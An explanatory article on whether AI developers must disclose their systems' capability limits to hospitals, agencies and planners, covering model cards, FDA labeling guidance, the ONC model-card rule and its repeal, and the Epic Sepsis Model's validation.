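# A developer's duty to disclose what its AI does poorly to hospitals, intelligence agencies and planners

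## What a capability limit is and why a developer may have to disclose it

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans and to flag patients who are getting worse. Intelligence agencies use it to sift reports, and armed forces and companies use it to help with plans. The system was usually built by another organisation, the developer, which has tested it at length and knows some of the tasks it does badly. The people who act on its output often do not know this. The duty to disclose capability limits is the moral or legal obligation to pass that knowledge to the institutional user, meaning the organisation that buys or deploys the system. People disagree about how far the duty reaches and whether disclosure changes decisions.

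### Limits, restrictions and disclaimers

A capability limit is a task, input or setting where a system performs poorly or unreliably, or has never been tested. Suppose a system that reads scans misses a third of small fractures in images from portable machines. A radiologist who knows this can recheck only those images. The misses are also a failure mode, a recurring kind of error that someone can describe in advance.

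A use restriction, unlike a capability limit, forbids a use by contract or policy. A developer may forbid something its system does very well, so a buyer can't infer from a ban on weapons design how good the designs would be. A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" applies to every system and every task, so it gives a doctor no reason to recheck one answer rather than another.

Untested uses count as limits, but a developer should distinguish them from measured weaknesses because they call for different responses. A hospital might run a trial if the developer says the system has not been tried on children, but should keep it off the paediatric ward if the developer says it fails on them.

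In practice developers mix these statements together. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), a study of how developers of generative AI document their models on open platforms, quotes a passage in which developers call their model unsuitable for "high-risk environments and critical decision-making contexts", decline to guarantee that its outputs are correct, and rule out using it to violate human rights. They may have called it unsuitable because of test results or a lawyer's caution, and a hospital has no way to tell which. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) call for three separate documents: one that informs, a policy that sets out acceptable uses, and a licence that gives the policy legal force.

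### What one score hides

Developers mostly describe performance with averages, which can hide a limit completely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four near-identical versions. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

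The usual score is the share of single tries that succeed, and the five best models got 96% to 98%. The stricter score is the chance that a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, or sixteen answers in total. If a model answers one version correctly in *c* of its 6 runs, the chance that 4 runs drawn from those 6 are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*a*,*b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Five correct runs out of six give 83% on the usual score but only 5/15, or one in three, on the stricter one, and this is then multiplied by the figures for the other three versions. The five best models averaged 86% on the stricter score, ranging from about 80% to 92%.

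The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. A model with 97.8% accuracy whose mistakes fell at random would get all sixteen answers right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had that accuracy but got all sixteen right 92.4% of the time, because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly and half from questions it answered correctly only on some runs. A developer can identify the questions its model always gets wrong, but it can only give a failure rate for the intermittent errors.

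Averages also combine different kinds of task. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic families under the strict rule, but 69.9% on visual ones. A buyer can't guess a model's weak spots from what people find hard. In a looser comparison on the opening question of each family, people did best on the visual families, where models did worst. The same Gemini model's overall score fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when it had less computation for reasoning, so a limit applies to a model in a particular configuration.

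These percentages do not estimate how often models fail at ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, most of the pictures were AI-generated, and none of the tasks was clinical or military. A buyer should worry instead about the gap between the two scoring methods.

### Why users do not catch the errors themselves

An undisclosed limit can do harm because users often don't check every answer. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes its two forms. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes a wrong dose that the software proposed. In an error of omission, the user overlooks something because the system raised no alarm, as when a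 radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked. Trials with doctors have measured the effect of wrong advice.

Omissions are a harder case for disclosure than wrong advice, because a user may doubt wrong advice on the screen but sees nothing to doubt when the system fails to raise an alarm. The user therefore has to know beforehand which cases the system tends to miss.

Users can also make the opposite error of ignoring good advice, and warnings can cause it. A blanket disclaimer can at best lower trust everywhere, including on the tasks the system does well. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To do this, a user needs to know where the system makes errors.

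### From the developer to the decision

Suppose a developer knows that its model misreads handwritten drug charts. For this knowledge to affect care, the developer has to write it down, and a software company that builds the model into a records product has to repeat it. The hospital's purchasing staff have to ask for it and understand it, and a local committee has to turn it into a rule or training. A nurse then has to remember it when a chart comes up on the screen, and act differently because of it.

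Information about a model's limits can get lost before it reaches the people who use the model. Developers may not write the limits down, or may let the document go out of date. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that developers rarely revise their documents after a major change to a model. A software company may also adapt the model, after which the original list of limits no longer describes the product.

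The best evidence concerns purchasing. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors to fill in a form with 23 open questions about their AI products. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Vendors did best at describing what their product was for. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number for it. One vendor, asked when its product works badly, answered that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". Another reported a 70% to 90% cut in report-writing time, which is a benefit but doesn't measure errors in the reports.

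The interviews help to explain this. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated theirs as advertising. Vendors also feared legal exposure and competitors. Although these buyers had asked the right question in writing, the sample is small and comes from local government, so it may not describe what an army or a large hospital group can learn from vendors in private talks.

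Local governance did not close the gap, since the coalition's review mainly checks that a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers. A limit can also become exaggerated as it is passed on. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, describes how a result about one model in one configuration reaches a clinician as the claim that language models fail at reading heart tracings. Only 18.4% of the papers the audit covered in full text gave the date of the test. A clinician who believes the general claim may dismiss a newer model that reads the tracings well.

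### Grounds of the duty

One reason to require disclosure is that the developer knows more about the system's limits than the buyer does. It has run the tests, seen the failures and heard complaints from other customers. This knowledge alone is weak grounds for a duty, since a shopkeeper need not mention the cheaper shop down the road. The case is stronger when the developer sells the system as a basis for decisions, because it then invites the buyer to depend on the system and knows that staff will act on the output without repeating the work.

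A capability limit can also harm people who never see any document about the system, such as a patient, a person named in an intelligence report, or a civilian near a target. A hospital may accept a risk to its own budget in return for a lower price, but it cannot accept a risk on a patient's behalf without knowing that the risk exists. Protecting these people seems to be the strongest reason to require disclosure, because it applies even when buyer and seller are equally expert.

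Honesty in selling is another reason to disclose. A developer that advertises 97% accuracy but doesn't mention a category in which its model scores 70% misleads buyers with true numbers. This reason applies in fewer cases than the others, because a developer that makes no claims about performance deceives nobody, even though the patient faces the same risk.

Such legal duties take several forms. A supplier is liable for failure to warn if it knew, or should have known, about a danger and its silence leads to harm. Misrepresentation covers false or misleading statements that induce someone to buy. A contract can include a promise about performance or an obligation to report defects. Regulation can require disclosure regardless of what the parties agree, as US rules on medical device labels do.

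In a negligence claim, following common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, which most tugs also lacked. The court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. If courts reasoned about AI in the same way, a developer could not excuse its failure to disclose a capability limit by showing that its competitors did the same.

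### Should an expert buyer test for itself?

The main argument against the duty is that hospitals, agencies and armies employ experts, who should test what they buy. This argument has considerable merit. A developer cannot foresee every ward, scanner and patient population. An intelligence agency may be the only party that can lawfully run the system on its own secret material. A buyer that relies on the vendor's list of weaknesses may also stop looking for others. External validation, which means testing on data from a place or period that the developer did not use, will always be partly the user's job.

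The argument assumes that the buyer has access to the exact version and settings its staff will use, realistic cases with known answers, and enough detail about the developer's tests to check them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they make public. The companies tended to publish many test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers. Kuehnert and colleagues report that both vendors and officials conceded that public agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers.

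The results of Kelly and colleagues also suggest that testing for a model's limits is expensive for buyers. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any errors had them in only one of the four versions. A buyer who tried a single version from such a family would miss the problem three times in four. To find it, the buyer needs to test several versions of each task, run each one repeatedly, and test again after every update. If the developer doesn't disclose the limit, each hospital has to pay for its own testing to learn what the developer could have explained in a paragraph.

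So the objection holds for local conditions the developer has never seen, but not for weaknesses it has already measured. An armed force with its own test ranges can test far more than a county hospital can, but it still cannot see the developer's internal results.

### Model cards and what developers write in them

A standard document for such disclosures has existed since 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reprints their template, which covers basic details of the model, its intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, performance measures, training and testing data, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The model's limits should emerge from a section on "factors", such as demographic groups, environmental conditions or types of equipment, and from the test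 results, since the template has no section titled "limitations". The results are broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors, which can reveal weaknesses that a single average would hide.

Developers adopted the format but mostly left out that part. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. All ten described the quality of the data, the training or the results, and six assessed the risks of using the model, but the cards rarely explained what makes accuracy rise or fall.

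Larger audits reached similar conclusions. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nearly all had a model card and three-quarters had some safety content, but the safety sections often used phrases such as "may generate harmful content" without naming any observed failure. The number of downloads did not predict how thorough a card was, so users do not seem to favour models whose developers are more candid. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) counted 64,116 cards with a section on risk and found that about 85% of those sections contained no substantive information.

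Estimates of how many developers document any limitations vary widely with the method. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, ran an automatic tool over 97,940 models and found an entry for limitations in 16.7% of them. The tool found no statement of intended use in any model, which cannot be right, so it probably undercounts limitations too. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for keywords and found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Developers also put some information in technical papers instead of cards, as *ES-Trace* (2026) found when it traced what they disclose about the ethical sourcing of code-writing models.

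Model cards can be better when someone pays for the work. In *Navigating Uncertainties*, one developer said that an ethics team had helped to write the section on bias, risks and limitations, the only section the developers did not write themselves.

The largest AI companies publish much longer documents, but these focus on dangers such as help with weapons, hacking and deception. The measures used to assess disclosure have shifted in the same direction. Wan and colleagues merged a previously separate category for limitations into "risks". The scorecard of Mamirov and colleagues covers hallucinations (confident false statements) and out-of-scope uses but not tasks that a model does poorly, so a developer could score well without telling a hospital that its model misreads drug charts.

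## US rules on what clinicians are told about medical AI

In most industries nobody has to write a model card, which helps explain why so many cards are nearly empty. American medicine has been an exception. For any AI product that counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the label, which is the information that must accompany the product. Since January 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health-record software, has required something close to a model card for the predictive tools in that software. In October 2026 ONC decided to abolish this requirement, partly because clinicians rarely opened the cards.

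### The label of a prescription device

Under US law, a device's labeling includes any written, printed or graphic matter on the product or its packaging, or accompanying it, such as the manual. The directions must allow a layperson to use the device safely and for its intended purpose if it is sold to the public, or a licensed practitioner to do so if it is a prescription device.

This standard does not mention AI, test results or capability limits, so the label has to state a limit only if clinicians need to know it to use the product "safely". For example, if a radiologist cannot safely use a fracture-reading system without knowing that it misses a third of small fractures in images from portable X-ray machines, a label that omits this arguably falls short. But the law does not settle how much a licensed expert needs to be told. The developer judges this first, and the FDA examines the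 proposed label when it reviews the product.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) lists what the label of an AI device should contain to help meet the legal standard. "Should" means the FDA recommends an item but a developer may satisfy the law in another way, so omitting a listed item is not in itself a violation.

### What the FDA recommends for AI devices

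The recommended label starts with a statement that the device uses AI and an explanation of what the AI does. It then lists the inputs, such as images or signals, along with compatible machines and acceptable ways of acquiring the data. A hospital would learn from this field whether the fracture-reading system supports portable X-ray machines. Developers should also explain what happens when an input is missing and what staff have to do to prepare the data.

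The FDA wants developers to explain what the output means and how clinicians should use it. A score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance of a fracture or only a high place in a ranking, and a doctor who confuses the two will misjudge the patient. Developers should also describe the degree of automation. A radiologist still reads the rest of an image after software marks suspicious spots, but software that moves apparently normal scans to the bottom of the pile can delay the radiologist's review, which is the only check on what the software missed.

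The FDA says the label should also describe the development data, including their sources, study sites, sample size and demographic make-up, and how experts decided the right answers. These details matter because a model can learn a misleading pattern from its data. In the FDA's example, if rulers appear in photographs mainly beside melanomas, a model may learn to detect rulers. Test data with the same pattern will not expose the mistake, so the agency says test data should generally come from different clinical sites. It says the label should describe the test data too.

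Performance figures should come with confidence intervals and a breakdown by important subgroups, such as age, sex, race, disease severity, geographic site and equipment. Suppose an AI system finds 270 of 300 fractures, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 86% to 93%. If 30 of those fractures were imaged on portable machines and the system found 27, the rate is still 90%, but the interval runs from about 74% to 97%. A clinician who saw only the two percentages would be led to think the system works as well with portable machines, when 30 fractures are too few to tell.

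Some devices let a hospital choose the score at which an alarm goes off. A lower threshold catches more patients but raises more false alarms, so the FDA recommends stating performance at each setting and explaining how users can see which one is active. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a device flags 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. On a ward where only 10 in 1,000 are ill, the same software raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is right and nurses there will have good reason to stop trusting it.

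The most important field here is the one for limitations. The FDA asks for all known limitations of the device and its models, including those too mild to justify a formal warning. Its example is a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. A clinician benefits from knowing how little data there was when the model suggests that diagnosis. The recommendation is demanding, but it covers only what the developer knows, so a developer that never tried portable machines has no known weakness on them to report. The fields for inputs and subgroups partly fill this gap, because an attentive reader can see which machines and patients were not tested.

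A label can also become wrong after the sale because scanners change and patient populations shift. The FDA notes that users may not notice the effect on performance. If safe use depends on monitoring by the hospital, the label should explain how to do it. Installation can also introduce errors. For example, a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a data field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what patients report.

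All this makes for a long document, which the FDA suggests organising with an optional model card. The agency supplies a basic format that summarises the model's intended use and users and the evidence for its safety and effectiveness. It also advises developers to put important information on the screen when a user needs it. That seems more likely to help clinicians at the bedside than any improvement to the manual, though it does little for the people who choose the product. The FDA counts those people as users too, including administrators who decide how to deploy a device.

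### Why safety engineers rank warnings last

The FDA asks developers for a risk management file and refers them to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The standard ranks safety measures by priority. A manufacturer should first try to remove the hazard through safer design and, if it can't, build protection into the device or the manufacturing process. Information for safety, which includes warnings and training, comes last.

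Safer design for the fracture-reading system would mean retraining the model on portable images until it reads them well. With built-in protection, the software would detect a portable image and either block the analysis or send the image straight to a radiologist. A warning would be a paragraph in the manual advising against relying on the system for such images.

The order reflects how much each measure depends on people. A better model helps every patient, whoever is on duty. A built-in block works as long as the software can recognise the case. A warning works only if it reaches the nurse and the nurse remembers it during a busy shift.

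Warnings are still useful because better measures are not always available. Software cannot block a case it cannot recognise, such as a patient with an undiagnosed rare disease. And if the system rejects every fourth image, staff may stop using it or find a way around the block. Some risk usually remains after design and protective measures have reduced it as far as possible, and the developer has to explain that risk on the label.

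This ranking limits what a developer can achieve by disclosure alone. If it could easily make the system reject portable images but instead mentions the problem on page 40 of a manual, it has been honest with the hospital but has still left patients at risk. The FDA treats missing or misunderstood information as a hazard in its own right, and points developers to usability testing as a way to check whether their measures against it work. A developer that relies on a label should therefore check whether clinicians understand it, which most publishers of model cards do not attempt.

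### What the public summaries contain

Many labels go only to customers, so outsiders can't easily audit them, but they can read the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers the documents for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages. Only 46.1% gave detailed results from a performance study.

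*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), an earlier audit by Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford University, looked more closely at how developers had tested their products, using the summaries of 130 devices. Fifty-nine summaries did not give the size of the test. Among the other 71, the median was 300 patients or images, about the size at which a subgroup result becomes too uncertain to use. Only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

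A fact missing from a summary may still appear in the label or in the confidential file that the FDA reviewed, so these figures probably overstate how much information customers lack. They better reflect what a hospital can learn while comparing products, before any vendor has agreed to share more. Both audits also predate the FDA's 2025 draft, which includes a sample public summary with a completed model card.

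### Decision support without a device label

Much hospital software never gets a device label. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify for this exclusion, software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals, and it must make its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

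The last condition is a kind of disclosure rule, since Congress accepted an explanation to the doctor in place of FDA review. It suits a program that recommends a lower dose, cites the guideline and displays the kidney test that triggered the advice. It works much less well for a statistical model, because a doctor who sees that a risk score combines 80 variables still has no practical way to check the score.

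A doctor can't tell from the basis of one recommendation how often such recommendations are wrong. For example, a doctor may understand the reasons for a dose without knowing that the program errs in one in ten cases when the patient is on dialysis. The doctor would need test results to learn that.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption. It kept the condition of independent review and moved towards less but more relevant information. There is a good argument for this, since a clinician who faces three screens of technical detail may check none of it. However, the developer usually decides what is relevant, and it has a commercial reason to treat its product's weaknesses as less relevant than a doctor would.

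### The 31 source attributes

ONC's rule applied to tools inside health-record systems, whether or not the FDA reviewed them. ONC certifies these systems through a voluntary programme, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so few serious vendors stay out. In a letter about the rule, the California Department of Justice (2026) cites ONC's estimate that almost every non-federal acute care hospital and roughly three in four office-based doctors use certified products.

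From January 2025, the rule known as HTI-1 covered predictive tools in certified systems, for example one that warns of sepsis or estimates a patient's chance of returning to hospital. For each such tool, the system had to let its users see 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, lists the main groups: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, the training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

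According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health information technology association, developers had to state in plain language a tool's output, its out-of-scope uses, and whether it drew on demographic data, social circumstances or health status. They could choose whether to show the text directly, place it behind further clicks or link to another page.

California's letter describes a case in which such a list could have helped. In 2019 researchers reported in *Science* on an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for intensive care management. It used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A doctor who received a list of names had little chance of working this out. A hospital committee would have had reason to ask whether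 cost was a good guide to illness if it had read on a card that the tool predicted cost.

Another of the letter's examples shows the limits of the approach. A University of California hospital in San Francisco used an algorithm to predict which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. The clinics double-booked poorer and marginalised patients more often. A card might have warned of uneven accuracy, but much of the harm came from how the clinics used the predictions. The hospital had to look at its own bookings to detect that harm.

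### ONC's case for repeal

ONC proposed the repeal in December 2025, in a rule known as HTI-5. Its central claims, as quoted in California's letter, began with the argument that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes. ONC also wrote that there was no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed any of them, and no published research showing that the requirement had helped health systems evaluate or use AI.

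ONC had other reasons too. Certified developers had complained that technology companies with similar products outside the programme did not face the same requirement. ONC also expected a lighter burden to encourage innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, by the time ONC issued the final rule, it was also arguing that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

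Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports an official projection of $1.55 billion in savings. That figure covers the entire rule, which also removes 14 unrelated certification requirements, so it can't serve as an estimate of what the model cards cost.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the repeal in February 2026. The state had been asking hospitals about their algorithms since August 2022. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They also generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because vendors treated the details as proprietary. Bonta argued that hospitals wanted the information ONC proposed to stop requiring, and that ONC should improve the cards if some hospitals found them hard to use.

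To show demand for transparency, the letter cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important, and support for public disclosure of limitations was strong. The coalition also introduced its model cards in 36 health systems.

This evidence is weaker than Bonta suggests. People who join a coalition to improve medical AI are likely to favour transparency, and people can call something important in a survey without reading it. The state's inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect, so its findings probably describe hospitals without the cards. They show that the problem was real, but not whether the cards solved it. The 36 health systems are better evidence because they took on some work. But ONC could reply that the government need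 not require model cards if hospitals and vendors will use them voluntarily.

Bonta is more persuasive about uneven rules. Certified developers may well have had a fair complaint that competitors did not face the same requirement, but that supports extending the requirement as much as abolishing it. The burden on developers is no better a reason to abolish it, because hospitals still need the information. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. HTI-1 had required developers to supply much of what hospitals need for this. After the repeal, hospitals still have that duty but must get the information another way.

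ONC's reliance on the FDA has a similar weakness. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, the repeal leaves only the rule against discrimination. Under that rule, a hospital might learn that a tool uses age as an input but not that it misses half the patients who are getting worse.

### Is a card that few people open useless?

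ONC's argument depends on inferring that the cards did little good from the claim that clinicians rarely consulted them. That claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. ONC reported an absence of public evidence, but it is hard to see where such evidence would have come from. Hospital committees do not normally publish what they read before buying software, and the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC published its proposal, which left little time to design, run and publish a study.

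The rule's design would also partly explain low use at the bedside. Developers could put the attributes behind a link, which a nurse with a deteriorating patient is unlikely to follow. Few people were likely to read the information in any case, since developers had to open it to a limited set of identified users, as the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported when ONC finalised HTI-1.

More fundamentally, counting readers is a poor way to measure the value of this document. Suppose a hospital's AI committee reads the card for a sepsis alert once, learns that the developer never tested the tool on children, and switches it off on the paediatric ward. Even if no doctor opens the card while the tool scores 40,000 adults over the next year, the card has changed the care of every child on that ward. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on HTI-5 opposed the removal,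 and some commenters made this point, naming governance, procurement and safety teams as the real readers. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with the removal.

A card can also be useful before anyone reads it, because a developer that has to publish validation results has a reason to validate its tool. After the purchase, the card is a record of what the developer promised, which a hospital can compare with what the tool does on its wards. An attorney general can use the card in the same way, and Bonta says in his letter that his office values the information as a regulator.

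Still, ONC was right that an unread card can't help a doctor notice a patient the software failed to flag, a point that defenders of the cards tend to pass over. If HTI-1 was meant to change decisions at the bedside, low readership there counts against it. A legal requirement also doesn't guarantee useful content. Cards written for ONC may have been as vague as the forms that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, in which case a committee would have gained little from reading them.

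On balance, the inference fails because ONC judged the cards mainly by readers who were never likely to use them. Still, nobody has shown that the cards improved a purchase or protected a patient. ONC would have done better to ask a sample of hospital committees what they did with the cards, then shorten or rewrite them. If it believed that clinicians ignore written information, the obvious next step from safety engineering was to require better design and built-in protection. Instead, HTI-5 removes the duties to describe predictive tools and to manage their risks.

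### The position in December 2026

ONC's final HTI-5 rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, also titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, listed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still ends the model card requirement, effective 28 December, and the 31 attributes remain a federal requirement until then.

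The FDA's document has moved more slowly. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a work plan from the agency's device centre, included a final version on the B-list, its lower-priority goals for the year. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the agency met the goal. Even a final guidance only makes recommendations, and the binding rule that a licensed practitioner must be able to use the device safely applies either way.

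From the end of December, a hospital that wants to know the limits of a predictive tool in its records system will mostly have to ask for this information in its contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements, require them again with each update, and keep their own records of the alerts and outputs that staff override.

In a Medicare pilot programme, vendors use AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. These figures are public because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Vendors did not have to disclose them on a label.

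Large hospital groups have lawyers to negotiate such terms and staff to keep such records. A small hospital that buys the same software on the vendor's standard contract may have neither. Such hospitals gained the most from a list that the vendor had to provide regardless of the contract.

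## The Epic Sepsis Model: a vendor's accuracy figures and a hospital's own test

A hospital that obtains a vendor's accuracy figures still has to check whether they hold for its own patients. The University of Michigan did this with the Epic Sepsis Model, an early-warning tool that hundreds of American hospitals had installed, and in 2021 its researchers reported far worse results than the vendor had. Epic has since released a new version, so the 2021 figures describe an older model, but they are still worth examining because the vendor and the hospital may both have calculated correctly.

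### What Epic told its customers

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it, and doctors can easily miss its vague early symptoms. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health-record software, designed its model to help staff catch cases sooner. The model turned data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the threshold score at which staff received an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

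By 2021 the model had 170 customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. In its documents, Epic gave the model's accuracy as 0.76 to 0.83.

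That figure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

### What Michigan found

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published their test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They compared the model's scores before onset with whether patients developed sepsis, using 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). Only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

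*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the original model and found an AUROC of 0.65, in line with Michigan's result. An earlier test was more favorable. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) described the model as moderately accurate across five hospitals and better than their existing warning system.

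In an interview with Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh traced the gap to two choices Epic had made, and did not accuse it of a miscalculation. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore measured how well the model predicted the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Michigan used a definition closer to the government's, which doesn't depend on billing codes alone. A buyer who saw only "0.76 to 0.83" could not have known that these figures depended so heavily on the definition of sepsis.

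### What the figures mean for 1,000 patients

At Michigan's sepsis rate of 6.6%, 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involve sepsis. The model catches 33% of these, or 22, and misses 44. It also raises false alarms for 17% of the other 934, or 159.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are right, also called the positive predictive value, is 22/181, or 12%. In general, with *p* for the rate of sepsis:

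share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

At a sepsis rate of 2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only one alert in 26 right.

Even the 22 correct alerts overstate how much the model helped, because doctors were already treating most of those patients. In the study, the model correctly flagged 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about 5 per 1,000 hospitalisations. Staff would therefore have answered 181 alerts to reach 5 patients who needed the help. About 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, leaving roughly 18 per 1,000 whom neither the software nor the staff caught in time.

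These counts assume that staff evaluate each patient only once. If they instead responded every time a score crossed the threshold, and wanted to catch sepsis less than four hours away, they would have to check 109 patients for each case found, Healthcare Innovation reports.

A hospital cannot fill in the table from an AUROC, which summarises how well a model ranks patients across every possible threshold and does not include the hospital's chosen threshold or its sepsis rate. The hospital needs its own sepsis rate and the model's sensitivity and specificity at that threshold. To decide whether the tool is worth having, it also needs to know how early the alerts come, how many are for patients staff would have missed, and how many alerts its nurses can answer. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which uses records from 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals, shows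 that a model with a higher AUROC can produce a less effective warning system when staff time is short.

### A score that followed the doctors

Doctors often act before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. They order a lactate test or a blood culture to look for bacteria, or they start antibiotics, and these orders go into the record that the model uses. If the score rises after the order, it may only reflect the doctor's suspicion, a problem researchers call label leakage.

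Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87 and the model caught 79% of cases. When they counted only the scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, the figures fell to 0.62 and 38%. With only the scores from before the first relevant order, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing. The model then caught one case in five, and one in twenty of its alerts was correct.

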